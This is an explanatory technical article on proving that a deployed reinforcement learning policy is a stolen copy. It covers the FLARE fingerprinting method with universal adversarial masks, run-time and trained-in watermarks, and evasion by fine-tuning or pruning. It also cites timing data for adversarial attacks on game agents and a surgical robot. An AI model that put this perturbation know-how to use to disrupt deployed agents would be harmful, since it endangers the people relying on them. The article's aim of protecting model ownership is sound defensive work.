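# Fingerprinting deployed reinforcement learning policies, and how it compares with watermarking them

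## What it means to prove that a deployed policy is a copy

Reinforcement learning trains a program, called the agent, by trial and error to make a sequence of decisions. This produces a policy, which is a function, now usually a neural network, that turns what the agent observes into an action. Policies play games, steer robots and run cooling systems. Training a good one can take a great deal of computing time and expertise, but the finished policy is a file of numbers that is easy to copy. Fingerprinting and watermarking are two families of methods that let an owner show that someone else's running agent contains a copy.

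### The loop, the return and the kinds of policy

At each time step the agent receives an observation, the policy picks an action, and the environment returns a reward (a number) and the next observation. In the Atari game Pong the observation is a few recent screen images, the action moves a paddle, and the reward is +1 for a point won and −1 for a point lost. One complete run, here a game to 21 points, is an episode. Training aims at a high return, which is the sum of the rewards from some moment on, usually with later rewards counting for less:

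$$G_t = r_t + \gamma r_{t+1} + \gamma^2 r_{t+2} + \dots$$

The discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1. In an example from the overview *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), γ is 0.99. A final reward of 1 is then worth 0.86 now if it is 15 steps away and 0.84 if it is 17 steps away, so the agent gains by finishing sooner.

A policy's actions can be discrete or continuous. Discrete actions are chosen from a short list. The Atari agents in *FLARE* (Tekgul and Asokan, 2023), the first fingerprinting method for reinforcement learning policies, had four to choose from. Continuous actions are quantities, such as the torque on a robot's joint. To test ownership, a verifier can check whether two policies chose the same discrete action, but two torques are almost never exactly equal, so the verifier has to measure how close they are.

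Papers in this field often use three training algorithms. DQN (deep Q-network) trains a network to estimate the return from each action, and the agent takes the action with the highest estimate. A2C (advantage actor-critic) trains an "actor" network to give each action a probability, and uses a second network, the "critic", to estimate whether an action turned out better than expected. PPO (proximal policy optimization) also trains an actor with a critic, but limits how far each update can move the policy.

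A policy may be deterministic or stochastic. As the textbook *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026) defines them, a deterministic policy maps each state to a single action and a stochastic one to a probability distribution, from which the agent then draws. For robots, Amir, Flageat and Prorok (2025), in *Remotely Detectable Robot Policy Watermarking*, write the usual stochastic form as

$$a = \mu(o) + \Sigma(o)\,\epsilon$$

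where μ(o) is the average action for observation o, Σ(o) sets how far the agent strays from it, and ε is fresh random noise at every step. Some watermarks live entirely in ε.

### The parties to the dispute

An owner has trained a policy, the source policy (Tekgul and Asokan call it the victim policy), and somebody else is running an agent for the same task. A verifier has to decide whether that agent's policy, the suspect policy, is a copy or was trained independently. In Tekgul and Asokan's setup, the verifier is a trusted third party who can inspect the source policy but has only black-box access to the suspect policy, which means seeing its actions but not its weights or training algorithm. The verifier may also alter what the suspect agent observes, as long as this does not delay or suspend the task.

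That last power is considerable, and other researchers assume less favourable conditions. In *Temporal Watermarks for Deep Reinforcement Learning Models* (Chen, Guo and colleagues, 2021), the owner does the checking by starting the suspect agent from chosen states and collecting its actions. In *A Watermark for Vision-Language-Action and World Action Models* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026), the owner can record only the commands that reach a robot's motors. On a single-arm robot, these may be only 7 of the 32 numbers the model outputs at each step. Amir and colleagues consider an auditor who may have only video footage.

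The papers also make different assumptions about the theft. In Tekgul and Asokan's version, the policy leaks through a hardware or software flaw, and the thief has the weights and can retrain them to hide the evidence. The thief suspects that an ownership test exists but doesn't know which one. Tekgul and Asokan also assume that the thief couldn't have trained an equally good policy alone, which is reasonable because otherwise there would be little reason to steal one. In Liu and colleagues' version, a reseller who never obtains the weights passes off a black-box service as its own, perhaps after clipping or smoothing its output. A method that works against the reseller may not work against a thief who has the weights.

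### Why scores and ordinary play prove little

On easy tasks, equal performance does not show that one policy is a copy of another, because an independent policy (one that somebody trained separately for the same task) can score just as well. Every Pong agent that Tekgul and Asokan trained, source or independent, won with the maximum score of +21. In *Sequential Triggers for Watermarking of Deep Reinforcement Learning Policies*, Behzadan and Hsu (2019) ran four policies trained with three different algorithms on CartPole, a pole-balancing task, and all four averaged 500 points out of 500.

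Scores vary more on harder tasks, but they aren't much more useful as evidence of copying. In Ms. Pac-Man, Tekgul and Asokan's A2C source policy averaged 3,316 points, while its five independent counterparts averaged between 1,670 and 2,552. But the two researchers had deliberately chosen their best agents as source policies, because those are the ones worth stealing. Another developer could reach the same score without copying. A lower score wouldn't clear a suspect either, since a copy may play worse after its new holder has altered it.

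Comparing the actions themselves is only slightly better. A task can have many good policies, and some states may have no single right action. In Pong, for example, the paddle can move almost anywhere while the ball is travelling away. When only one action will work, such as when the ball is about to pass the paddle, every competent agent takes it, so agreement there is not evidence of copying. Disagreement does not rule out copying either, because a modified copy can act differently from its source. A single different action also changes the next observation, so even two runs of the same stochastic policy soon diverge. Useful evidence has to come from responses that the source policy shares only with its copies and that skill at the task does not explain.

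### Watermarks and fingerprints

The methods differ in where they get such a response. In practice, they also differ in what the owner must do before release and what the verifier must control at test time.

| Method | Owner's work before release | Verifier's needs at test time |
|---|---|---|
| Trained-in watermark | Train or fine-tune the policy until it gives an unusual response in chosen states | Control over the states the suspect agent meets, so that the chosen ones occur |
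| Run-time watermark | Replace the random numbers the policy uses when choosing actions with numbers generated from a secret key; the weights stay as they are | The key, and a record of the agent's actions or motion |
| Fingerprint | Nothing to the policy itself | Control over the observations, in order to add a small disturbance to them |

Watermarking a policy no longer requires changing its training. Tekgul and Asokan could fairly say that this requirement set it apart from fingerprinting, because the only two watermarks they had to compare against, Behzadan and Hsu's and that of Chen and colleagues, are both trained in. People still define the difference this way, but three other methods work without any retraining. Amir and colleagues key the noise of a policy that is already trained, Liu and colleagues key the random seed from which a robot model generates its movements, and *Decision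 Uncertainty-Oriented Watermarking (DUOW)* (2026) hides a mark in the choice between equally suitable agents within a larger system. Even a deterministic policy, which has no noise to key, can carry a signal if its operator adds a little noise, as Chang, Amir and colleagues (2026) do in *Robot Motion as a Keyed Communication Channel*.

A run-time watermark is in the sampler rather than the weights, so a thief who takes the weights and supplies fresh random numbers has an unmarked policy. Liu and colleagues therefore restrict their claim to suspects that still run the owner's keyed sampler.

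Researchers use the word "fingerprint" for several things. Liu and colleagues call their keyed watermark a fingerprint. Two methods for language models, *MergePrint* (2024) and *iSeal* (2025), insert "fingerprints" into the model before release. *MergePrint* does this by training the model to give a secret output to a secret input, so in the table's terms the result is a trained-in watermark. A third usage is unrelated to theft. *Policy Evaluation Networks* (2020) introduced "network fingerprinting", which summarises a policy by feeding it a fixed set of artificial probe states and recording its outputs. *Deterministic Exploration via Stationary Bellman Error Maximization* (Griesbach and D'Eramo, 2024) gives one network such a list as a description of another network's current state in training. This kind of summary may describe a policy well, but it isn't designed to differ from the summary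 of an honest competitor's policy.

*ORL-AUDITOR*, by Du, Chen and colleagues, addresses the related question of whether somebody trained a model on a particular dataset, but a model trained on that dataset is not necessarily a copy of any particular policy.

### Adversarial examples and universal masks

The fingerprints that matter for ownership exploit a weakness of neural networks. An adversarial example is an input with a small, deliberate change that makes the network give a different answer; for a policy, the answer is an action. Ordinarily one computes a separate change for each input. A universal mask is a single fixed change r that works on almost any observation s. Formally, it satisfies

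$$P\big(\pi(s+r) \neq \pi(s)\big) \ge \delta, \qquad \max_i |r_i| \le \epsilon$$

where π(s) is the action the policy picks, ε is the most by which the mask may alter any one input value, and δ is the fooling rate the mask has to reach. The fooling rate is the share of observations on which the mask changes the policy's action.

As a toy example of how this can expose a copy, suppose that an observation is the brightness of three pixels, each from 0 to 1. The source policy moves the paddle up if the first pixel is brighter than the second, and down otherwise. An independent policy has learned to compare the first pixel with the third. The mask is (−0.05, +0.05, −0.05).

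| Observation | With the mask | Source policy | Independent policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.56, 0.50, 0.48 | 0.51, 0.55, 0.43 | up, then down | up, still up |
| 0.38, 0.30, 0.33 | 0.33, 0.35, 0.28 | up, then down | up, still up |
| 0.73, 0.70, 0.62 | 0.68, 0.75, 0.57 | up, then down | up, still up |
| 0.90, 0.60, 0.70 | 0.85, 0.65, 0.65 | up, still up | up, still up |

Without the mask the two policies agree on all four observations and look like the same policy. With it, the source policy changes its action three times out of four, a fooling rate of 0.75, and the independent policy never does. Their action agreement, meaning the share of masked observations on which both choose the same action, falls to 0.25. An exact copy of the source would still score 1. (The toy flatters the method in one respect and undersells it in another. I.e., the mask was easy to find because both rules are visible,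 but it can only push "up" towards "down". A network that reads thousands of pixels and chooses among several actions gives a mask more room, since many tiny changes add up.)

Single adversarial examples work as fingerprints for image classifiers, which handle each query independently. A deployed agent is in the middle of a task, and a verifier would have to interrupt the task to show it a prepared state. A universal mask avoids this because it can be added to whatever the agent is observing.

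Adversarial changes often transfer, meaning that a change computed against one network also fools others with the same task. This helps an attacker, but a mask that fools every Pong agent cannot show which ones are copies. The owner needs a mask that fools copies, including altered ones, but not independent policies. Lukas and colleagues named this property conferrability in their work on classifiers.

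### What a sound test has to do

Tekgul and Asokan require a fingerprint to detect stolen policies (effectiveness), avoid flagging independent ones (integrity), and withstand attempts to modify the copy or evade the test (robustness). Effectiveness and integrity are only meaningful together, since a test that labeled every policy "stolen" would be perfectly effective but would also flag every independent policy.

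A thief can alter a copied policy by fine-tuning it, which means training it a little further, or by pruning it, which means deleting its least important connections. A robust test must still identify the altered copy if it plays well. If the thief had to ruin the policy to escape detection, Tekgul and Asokan still count the test as robust, because little worth stealing remains. Chen and colleagues add that the test should use states from the ordinary range of the task, because an operator who can recognise the test can falsify the answers.

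Integrity and robustness pull against each other. Yang, Geng and colleagues (2026), in *Fingerprinting Deep Neural Networks for Ownership Protection*, work this out for classifiers. They find the smallest change d that flips the protected model's answer, then stretch it by a factor τ. Stretch too little, and a slight modification of the copy undoes the flip; stretch too much, and independent models flip as well. The usable range is

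$$1 + \frac{2e}{c\,\lVert d\rVert} \;<\; \tau \;<\; \frac{m}{2L\,\lVert d\rVert}$$

Here e is the most that a thief's modifications shift the model's raw output scores, and c is how steeply the protected model's preference changes at the point where its answer flips. On the right, m is the margin by which independent models score the original answer above the alternatives, and L is how fast their scores can change with the input. Yang and colleagues discard inputs for which the lower limit exceeds the upper one. The formula does not carry over directly to policies, because it relies on independent models agreeing on the right answer, and for policies there often isn't one.

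The remaining requirement is that the agent can still do its job. A watermarked agent must meet this requirement all the time. Chen and colleagues want the marked policy to collect, with probability close to 1, at least as much reward as the unmarked one, minus a small tolerance. A fingerprint disturbs the agent only during the test. Tekgul and Asokan measure that disturbance as impact, which is the return lost during the test divided by the difference between the normal return and the worst possible return. If a Pong agent normally wins by 21 points and could at worst lose by 21, winning by 17 during the test means it has lost 4 of a possible 42 points, an impact of about 0.1.

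## Making a fingerprint from a finished policy

FLARE turns a finished policy into a list of up to ten universal masks. The owner supplies the source policy, weights included, and five independent policies for the same task. The source policy plays one episode, and FLARE saves every state that comes up, meaning the screen images that the policy reads at each step. FLARE then repeats these steps until it has ten masks or has run through 1,000 episodes:

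1. Draw 100 of the saved states at random.
2. Work out from them a candidate mask that should mislead the source policy but not the independent ones.
3. Let the source policy play another episode, and check on its states how the candidate affects each policy.
4. Keep the candidate if it scores high enough.

A Pong episode has about 2,000 states, so FLARE can draw 100 of them in more than $10^{160}$ ways and won't run out of candidates. But the candidates may lack variety, because every draw comes from the same recorded episode and the algorithm doesn't stop a new mask from closely resembling one already on the list. Ten masks may therefore provide fewer than ten separate pieces of evidence.

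### From a loss to a mask

To find a candidate, FLARE needs a number that is high when a mask misleads the source policy and leaves the independent policies alone. Tekgul and Asokan use this loss, averaged over the set I of independent policies:

$$\mathcal{L}(s, r) = \ell\big(\pi_V(s+r),\, a_V\big) \;-\; \frac{1}{|I|}\sum_{i \in I} \mathbb{1}[a_V = a_i]\;\ell\big(\pi_i(s+r),\, a_i\big)$$

Here s is a saved state and r is the mask. The source policy is π_V, and a_V is the action it chooses at s without the mask; π_i and a_i are defined the same way for independent policy i. The function ℓ is the cross-entropy, which here equals −ln p, where p is the probability that a policy assigns to its original action with the mask applied.

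Suppose a mask cuts the source policy's probability for its original action to 0.1. The first term is then −ln 0.1 = 2.30. If the independent policies chose the same action and still give it a probability of 0.8 under the mask, the second term subtracts only 0.22, and the loss is 2.08. A mask that cut every policy's probability to 0.1 would have a loss of 2.30 − 2.30 = 0, because it would not help distinguish copies of the source policy from independent policies.

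The factor 𝟙[a_V = a_i] is 1 when the source policy and the independent policy choose the same action without the mask, and 0 otherwise. If they agree, changing one policy's action while keeping the other's fixed makes them differ. If they already disagree, keeping the independent policy's action fixed wouldn't help, because the source policy might switch to that action.

The loss does not specify which action the source policy should switch to, because an exact copy will switch to the same action anyway.

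The next step is to find the mask that raises this loss. FLARE computes the gradient of the loss at each of the 100 states, which is a list showing, for every pixel, how fast the loss would rise if that pixel became brighter. It averages the 100 lists and then pushes every pixel in the direction that raises the loss, by the full amount allowed:

$$r = \epsilon \cdot \mathrm{sign}\Big(\frac{1}{100}\sum_{j=1}^{100} \nabla_{s_j}\, \mathcal{L}(s_j, r)\Big)$$

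The limit ε is 0.05, a twentieth of the brightness range if that range is 0 to 1. Tekgul and Asokan chose it by trying several values, because a stronger mask misleads the source policy more reliably but is also more likely to mislead independent policies.

This way of building a mask comes from research on attacks. An earlier attack by Xiao and colleagues averaged the gradients over the first states of an episode and added the result to the remaining states. The attacker had to pause the game for the calculation and repeat it in every episode. *Real-time Adversarial Perturbations against Deep Reinforcement Learning Policies* (Tekgul, Wang and colleagues, 2021) moved the calculation to before the game, so that one mask would work for all later episodes. This attack uses only the first term of the loss, since an attacker has no reason to leave other policies unaffected. Adding the second term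 turns the attack into a possible fingerprint.

The three-pixel toy example above is small enough to work through. There the source policy compares the first pixel with the second, and the independent policy compares the first with the third. Suppose that each gives "up" a probability of $1/(1+e^{-10d})$, where d is the brightness difference it looks at. Both choose "up" on all four observations, so the factor 𝟙 is always 1. These are the average gradients:

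| | First pixel | Second pixel | Third pixel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source policy's term | −2.84 | +2.84 | 0 |
| Independent policy's term | −2.64 | 0 | +2.64 |
| First row minus second row | −0.20 | +2.84 | −2.64 |
| Mask | −0.05 | +0.05 | −0.05 |

The result matches the mask from the example, but only narrowly. Darkening the first pixel disturbs both policies almost equally, so its entry, −0.20, is much closer to zero than the other two, and taking the sign discards that difference. If the independent policy had been slightly less sure of its choices, the entry would have been positive and the mask would have brightened the first two pixels equally. The source policy compares those two pixels, so its action would never have changed. Because a candidate can fail in this way, FLARE has to test each one.

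### Scoring a candidate

The test uses all N states of a new episode played by the source policy. The independent policies don't play. FLARE only asks which action each of them would choose in the states that the source policy reached. It measures the fooling rate δ and, for each independent policy, the action agreement AA:

$$\delta(r) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{t=1}^{N} \mathbb{1}\big[\hat\pi_V(s_t + r) \neq \hat\pi_V(s_t)\big], \qquad AA_i(r) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{t=1}^{N} \mathbb{1}\big[\hat\pi_V(s_t+r) = \hat\pi_i(s_t+r)\big]$$

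The hat means the action that a policy actually chooses. Both numbers matter. A mask that changed nothing would leave every policy playing normally, and agreement in normal play proves little. FLARE combines them into a non-transferability score:

$$nts(r) = \delta(r) \times \max_{i \in I}\big(1 - AA_i(r)\big)$$

A mask goes on the list if its fooling rate is at least 0.8 and its score is at least 0.7. The toy mask meets neither threshold. Its fooling rate is 0.75, its agreement with the independent policy is 0.25, and its score is 0.75 × 0.75 = 0.56.

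If a mask only just reaches the fooling rate of 0.8, the other factor has to be at least 0.7 / 0.8 = 0.875, so the lowest agreement with any independent policy can be at most 0.125. Tekgul and Asokan give this figure as the requirement and point out that it is well below the 0.25 expected from random choice among four actions. However, this is the strictest case, because the limit rises with the fooling rate. It is 0.22 at a fooling rate of 0.9 and 0.30 at 1.0, which is above the chance level.

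A bigger weakness is the maximum in the formula. The largest value of 1 − AA belongs to the independent policy that agrees least with the source policy, so the other four don't affect the score at all. Take a mask with a fooling rate of 0.9 and agreements of 0.10, 0.30, 0.45, 0.60 and 0.70 with the five independent policies. The result depends heavily on how one combines the five numbers:

| Which agreement counts | Calculation | Score | Verdict at 0.7 |
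|---|---|---|---|
| The lowest (the printed formula) | 0.9 × (1 − 0.10) | 0.81 | keep |
| The average | 0.9 × (1 − 0.43) | 0.51 | reject |
| The highest | 0.9 × (1 − 0.70) | 0.27 | reject |

FLARE would keep this mask, although two of the five independent policies choose the same action as the source policy more than half the time. In the later test of a live agent, a mask counts as evidence of theft if the agent agrees with the source policy at least half the time. The owner would therefore knowingly include a mask that wrongly counts as evidence against two independent policies.

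The maximum appears to be intentional. Tekgul and Asokan's appendix restates the rule equivalently in terms of the minimum agreement, and their slides for the 2023 conference talk show the same formula. The loose filter did no visible harm in their experiments, since the average agreement of independent policies during testing stayed below one half for every source policy. The loss had already pushed the masks away from all five independent policies, and each verdict uses ten masks, not one. But somebody fingerprinting a new policy would do better to score each mask by the highest agreement, or at least by the average. This takes no extra computation, because FLARE has to compute all five agreements anyway.

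### What it costs

Each trial takes one episode of play and one gradient calculation. Tekgul and Asokan needed between 10 and 110 trials to collect ten masks:

| Source policy | Trials | Share of candidates kept |
|---|---|---|
| Pong, A2C | 34 | 29% |
| Pong, DQN | 46 | 22% |
| Pong, PPO | 14 | 71% |
| Ms. Pac-Man, A2C | 110 | 9% |
| Ms. Pac-Man, DQN | 38 | 26% |
| Ms. Pac-Man, PPO | 10 | 100% |

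Tekgul and Asokan attribute the 110 trials to high agreement with some of the independent policies. This is hard to reconcile with the printed formula, under which high agreement with some of them isn't enough to reject a mask as long as one disagrees. Either all five agreed too often with the source policy on the rejected masks, or the experiments used a stricter rule than the printed one.

Running 110 episodes takes little computing compared with training. Most of the computing goes into training policies to compare with the source, which happens before the first trial. The source policy itself needs no retraining, but Tekgul and Asokan trained five independent policies for each of their six source policies, thirty in all, with the same network architecture and training algorithm as the source. An Atari agent takes from a couple of hours to a day to train, so the comparison set for one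 fingerprint takes roughly half a day to five days of computing.

An owner may already have such policies. Because training runs vary a lot, a developer might train six agents and release the best one, leaving five spares. The spares would have to be reasonably good at the task to stand in well for an honest competitor's policy. Nobody is going to have five spares of a policy that took months and a large budget to train, and in that case fingerprinting may save nothing over a trained-in watermark, which needs one altered training run.

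### What FLARE took from image classifiers

Owners of image classifiers had a similar problem earlier, and FLARE combines two of the solutions. Lukas, Zhang and Kerschbaum (2019), in *Deep Neural Network Fingerprinting by Conferrable Adversarial Examples*, looked for conferrable images, meaning ones that only the protected model and its copies misclassify in the same way. To find them, they trained 18 copies on the protected model's answers and 18 independent models on the true labels. They then scored each altered image x by

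$$\mathrm{Confer}(x) = T_{\text{copies}}(x) \times \big(1 - T_{\text{independent}}(x)\big)$$

where T is the share of models in a group that give the chosen wrong answer, and they kept images that scored at least 0.95. On CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten classes, the resulting fingerprints separated retrained copies from independent models perfectly. An older fingerprint, tested on the same task, did only slightly better than guessing, with an area under the ROC curve of 0.63 (1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance).

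FLARE's score has the same form, success on one side multiplied by failure on the other, but it is much more lenient. Lukas and colleagues use 18 models in each group, so a single exception on either side lowers their score to 17/18, or 0.944, and the image is rejected. In FLARE's printed formula, one independent policy that disagrees is enough for a mask to be accepted. Lukas and colleagues also measure success on actual copies, whereas FLARE trains no copies and measures it only on the source policy. This is the main reason FLARE needs five extra models instead of 36, but it leaves open whether a mask will still work on a copy that the thief has altered.

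The idea of using one mask for every input comes from *Fingerprinting Deep Neural Networks Globally via Universal Adversarial Perturbations* (Peng, Li and colleagues, 2022). A single altered image probes the model's decision boundary (the surface in the space of inputs where its answer changes) at one spot, which may shift when somebody copies the model. A universal mask has to push many inputs across the boundary, so it reflects the boundary's overall shape. Peng and colleagues computed masks for protected models, their copies and independent models trained on the same data. On Fashion-MNIST, a set of small pictures of clothing, the copies' masks were about three times closer to the protected model's masks than the independent models' masks were, by the paper's measure of inconsistency. This is some of the best evidence for the assumption behind FLARE, although it concerns classifiers.

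Peng and colleagues add the protected model's mask to a set of images and record the suspect's output for each image with and without it. They choose the images by sorting the training data into clusters and taking one from each, so that the test reaches many parts of the boundary. They train a separate network on known copies and known independent models to turn two such records into a similarity score. The test needed only 20 fingerprints to identify copies with more than 99.99% confidence.

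Neither test works unmodified on an agent in the middle of a game. Both rely on a hand-picked set of unrelated inputs, and a verifier could show these to an agent only by interrupting its task or by building a special environment that jumps from one situation to another.

Many states also have no single right action, so it is unclear what would count as a shared mistake. Peng and colleagues spread their test over different "source classes" and "target classes", but one can't do the same with a policy, because states don't belong to actions in the way that pictures of frogs belong to the class "frog". Their records also contain the classifier's confidence in every class, while a verifier with black-box access to an agent sees only the action it takes.

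FLARE avoids these difficulties because it only compares the suspect's action with the source policy's action in the same masked state. The comparison doesn't depend on whether either action is correct, and it can use any state the game produces.

### Why the smallest mask is a poor fingerprint

Another standard method builds a universal mask by going through the saved states one by one. Whenever the current mask fails to change the action, the method looks for the smallest extra change that would do so, adds it to the mask, and trims the result to the limit ε. It stops when the fooling rate is high enough. The resulting mask tends to be smaller than ε, whereas FLARE's mask always uses the full ε.

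Tekgul and Asokan ran minimum-size masks through the rest of their procedure. For five of the six source policies, they could use the masks to identify exact copies without falsely accusing independent policies. For the Ms. Pac-Man DQN agent, they found no suitable mask within the limit of 0.05, and larger masks led to false accusations.

The masks did badly once a copy had changed. Tekgul and Asokan fine-tuned copies for another 200 episodes and looked at masked states in which the source policy had changed its action. On these, an unaltered copy would always agree with the source. They separated states in which the fine-tuned copy and the source would have acted alike without the mask from states in which they would have acted differently, and reported results for the four agents that still played acceptably after fine-tuning:

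| Fine-tuned copy | Alike without mask: minimum-size | Alike without mask: full-size | Different without mask: minimum-size | Different without mask: full-size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pong, A2C | 0.78 | 0.94 | 0.69 | 0.92 |
| Pong, DQN | 0.12 | 0.92 | 0.24 | 0.94 |
| Pong, PPO | 0.40 | 0.98 | 0.41 | 0.87 |
| Ms. Pac-Man, A2C | 0.53 | 0.64 | 0.58 | 0.55 |

In Pong, with minimum-size masks, the fine-tuned DQN copy agreed with its source in only 12% of the states where both would normally have acted alike, so the test would have failed to identify the copy as stolen. With full-size masks, they agreed in 92% of those states. More surprisingly, the figures on the right show that a full-size mask usually forced the copy into the same action as the source even where fine-tuning had changed what the copy would normally do.

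Ms. Pac-Man doesn't show the same pattern. Its figures are close together and vary widely between episodes (standard deviations of 0.36 to 0.43), so they give little reason to prefer either method. The minimum-size masks even had higher fooling rates in that game, 0.76 against 0.68 and 0.91 against 0.64. Across both games, minimum-size masks fooled the source policy less often in five of the eight comparisons Tekgul and Asokan report, which they describe as almost all cases. The evidence for full-size masks comes from the agreement figures in Pong.

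Tekgul and Asokan's explanation is mostly geometric, and the toy example illustrates it. In the third observation, the first pixel is brighter than the second by 0.03, so changing that difference by 0.031 is enough to turn "up" into "down". Suppose fine-tuning shifts the copy slightly toward "up", so that it moves down only when the second pixel is brighter by at least 0.01. The minimal change no longer works on the copy, because it leaves the second pixel brighter by only 0.001. The full mask changes the difference by 0.10, which leaves the second pixel brighter by 0.07, so both policies still move down. Yang and colleagues enlarge their minimal changes for classifiers for the same reason.

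Tekgul and Asokan also offer an explanation specific to reinforcement learning. A policy may treat two nearly identical screens very differently because they belong to different phases of play. They suggest that full-size masks change a state enough that the policy treats it as part of another phase, while minimum-size masks find a nearby weak spot that slight retraining removes. This is plausible, but the experiment can't confirm it. It can't even isolate the effect of size, because the two kinds of mask also use different losses, and only FLARE's takes the independent policies into account. Enlarging the minimum-size masks to the full 0.05 and repeating the test would show how much of the difference is due to size alone.

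Tekgul and Asokan think that using minimum-size masks would require a loss that includes modified copies of the source policy or accounts for the order of events in the game. Including copies would bring back much of the training that FLARE avoids.

### Where the method applies, and what came after it

Tekgul and Asokan tested FLARE only on Pong and Ms. Pac-Man, with agents that chose from four actions. They also assumed that the agent can see everything relevant about the state of the game, which is often untrue in real tasks. A policy that relies on memory may respond differently to the same masked image depending on what it saw earlier. A verifier would then have to feed the source policy the suspect's entire history to compare the two fairly.

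The basic measurement appeared before FLARE in Wang's 2022 University of Waterloo thesis, *Security and Ownership Verification in Deep Reinforcement Learning*. Wang measured how often a suspect agent and the owner's agent chose the same action under universal masks. Copies agreed with the owner's agent more often than independent agents did, by up to 50 percentage points. Wang had worked on the earlier attack with Tekgul and Asokan, who thank her for exploring a different fingerprinting approach with them before FLARE.

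No later fingerprinting method for reinforcement learning policies seems to have appeared by December 2026, for either discrete or continuous actions. The lack of one matters more for continuous actions, because most robots are controlled with them. Tekgul and Asokan expected FLARE to extend to continuous actions, with the verifier checking how far the suspect policy's action moves from its original value, but they left this to future work.

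Tekgul and colleagues found that universal masks also disrupt agents in two simulated robot-movement tasks, but they used the masks as attacks and did not look for ones that spare independent policies. Fingerprinting these agents would also require new definitions of the scores, because almost any mask changes a motor command by some tiny amount, so the fooling rate would be close to 100% for every mask. They would have to specify how large a change counts, perhaps separately for each joint. The verifier would also have to show that a mask pushes the suspect off course in the same direction as the source policy and by a similar amount, since it might push an independent policy off course as well. If the policy adds random noise to its actions, this comparison would need many time steps to average the noise out.

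Robotics researchers, such as Amir and colleagues and Liu and colleagues, have used run-time watermarks instead. Fingerprinting has advanced mainly for other kinds of model. *Targeted Counterfactual Fingerprinting for Black-Box LLM Ownership Verification* (2026) tests language models using only the answers they pick. It checks whether altered questions that lead the owner's model to a particular answer also lead the suspect model to that answer. It criticises an earlier method whose prompts are so specific to one model that they miss fine-tuned or compressed copies, much the same failure that Tekgul and Asokan saw with minimum-size masks.

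Tekgul and Asokan also suggest replacing artificial masks with natural changes in a policy's surroundings, which policies often handle badly. For a robot, this could be easier to arrange than altering its camera images. But the owner would have to find a change that the source policy and its copies react to differently from independent policies, and nobody has yet shown that such changes exist.

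## Running the test: changing what the agent observes while it acts

To test a suspect agent, the verifier adds the masks to its observations while it plays, one mask per episode. Tekgul and Asokan's procedure runs as follows:

1. The verifier watches the suspect agent play one normal episode and counts its states.
2. In a new episode, the verifier picks a random starting moment that should leave room for 40 more states.
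3. The verifier adds one mask to each of the next 40 states before the agent receives it, and records the agent's actions.
4. The verifier gives the source policy the same 40 masked states and records which actions it would have taken.
5. The verifier calculates the action agreement over the 40 states, then returns to step 2 with the next mask.

Each mask provides one vote on whether the suspect policy is a copy.

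With ten masks, the test takes 11 episodes and 400 masked states. Each mask is applied to 40 states, which is about 2% of a Pong episode and 4% to 5% of a Ms. Pac-Man episode. At normal game speed, with an agent that acts 15 times a second, a mask stays on for 2.7 seconds and the whole Pong test takes about 25 minutes.

Tekgul and Asokan chose 40 states after trying several window lengths. For the Pong DQN agent, a longer window hardly changed the agreement, but the agent's return fell steadily. (The slides for Tekgul and Asokan's conference talk give a longer window, of up to 100 states.)

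The procedure doesn't check whether the mask still changes the source policy's action during the test. The owner chose the masks using states that the source policy reached, but the suspect agent may reach different ones. If a mask has no effect there, agreement is no stronger evidence than it is in normal play. A careful verifier would also record what the source policy would do in each of the 40 states without the mask, which takes little extra work because the verifier already has that policy.

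### Why the verifier has to add the mask during play

In the typical case that *LiteGuard* (2026) describes, the thief offers the stolen model as an online service, and the owner can send it a fixed set of inputs. But a working agent's actions partly determine what it observes next. If the agent moves its paddle up where a recording shows the paddle moving down, the next recorded screen no longer matches the game.

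For the same reason, the source policy can't play an episode of its own for comparison. Suppose a slightly altered copy agrees with its source in 95% of masked states. If both started from the same screen and played separately, they would have only a 0.95⁴⁰, or 13%, chance of still seeing the same screens 40 actions later. In FLARE, only the suspect agent plays, and the verifier computes what the source policy would have done in its place.

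The verifier therefore has to sit between the policy and the game or sensors, so that it can change each observation before the policy receives it. During the episode, it only has to add the mask and keep a record. It can run the source policy afterwards, because 400 states of four small grey images take up only about 11 megabytes in total.

### The time available

Tekgul and Asokan's ban on delaying the agent has a practical reason. A real-time environment keeps changing while an agent computes, so a late action may no longer suit the situation (*Enabling Realtime Reinforcement Learning at Scale with Staggered Asynchronous Inference*, 2024). Even short delays can matter. *Learning to Act While Waiting* (2026) presents a method for fine-tuning robot policies that respond slowly. In a simulated swimming task, the method brought a significant improvement only when its own delay was below two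 or three time steps.

A universal mask is ready before the episode starts, which saves almost all of the work. Tekgul, Wang and colleagues measured how long different attacks took and compared this with the time available, meaning the interval between frames minus the agent's own response time. Their last two agents are simulated walking robots:

| Agent | Time available | Add a finished mask | Calculate a new change for one state | Calculate a new mask from many states |
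|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pong, DQN | 16.3 ms | 0.027 ms | 1.3 ms | 5,300 ms |
| Pong, PPO | 15.7 ms | 0.027 ms | 2.1 ms | 7,020 ms |
| Pong, A2C | 15.7 ms | 0.027 ms | 2.1 ms | 7,200 ms |
| Walker2d, PPO | 7.9 ms | 0.029 ms | 0.31 ms | 20 ms |
| Humanoid, PPO | 7.9 ms | 0.024 ms | 0.35 ms | 20 ms |

Adding a finished mask takes less than 0.4% of the available time, but calculating a new one from many states takes too long for every agent in the table. Pong, for example, would advance about 102 states before the mask was ready.

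Calculating a new change for a single state fits easily within the time limit, so speed alone doesn't rule out fresh calculations for networks this small. They would be slower for a fingerprint than for an attack, though, because FLARE's loss involves five independent policies as well as the source policy. Running all six in turn might take 8 to 13 ms in Pong, which is close to the limit.

For larger policies, calculating a new change for each image takes too long. In *Adversarial Vulnerabilities of Learned Telesurgery Policies*, Jin, Chen and colleagues (2026) altered the camera images of a surgical robot in a laboratory. Applying a fixed mask took 0.1 ms per image, whereas calculating a new change in several steps took between 84 ms and 5.3 seconds, depending on the policy. A camera that records 30 images a second leaves only 33 ms between them.

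A slow verifier may also reveal the test. Jin and colleagues showed nine students recordings of the disturbed robot and asked them to press a key when they noticed something wrong. The students took 1.8 seconds on average when the disturbance was freshly calculated, because the video visibly slowed down, and 6.3 seconds when it was a fixed mask.

### Frames already in memory

Most Atari policies read a stack of four frames, because a single frame doesn't show which way objects are moving. When the newest frame arrives, the agent has already stored the other three, and a verifier who controls only the incoming images can't change them. This is a second problem for fresh calculations, because a change calculated for the whole stack also has to alter the stored frames.

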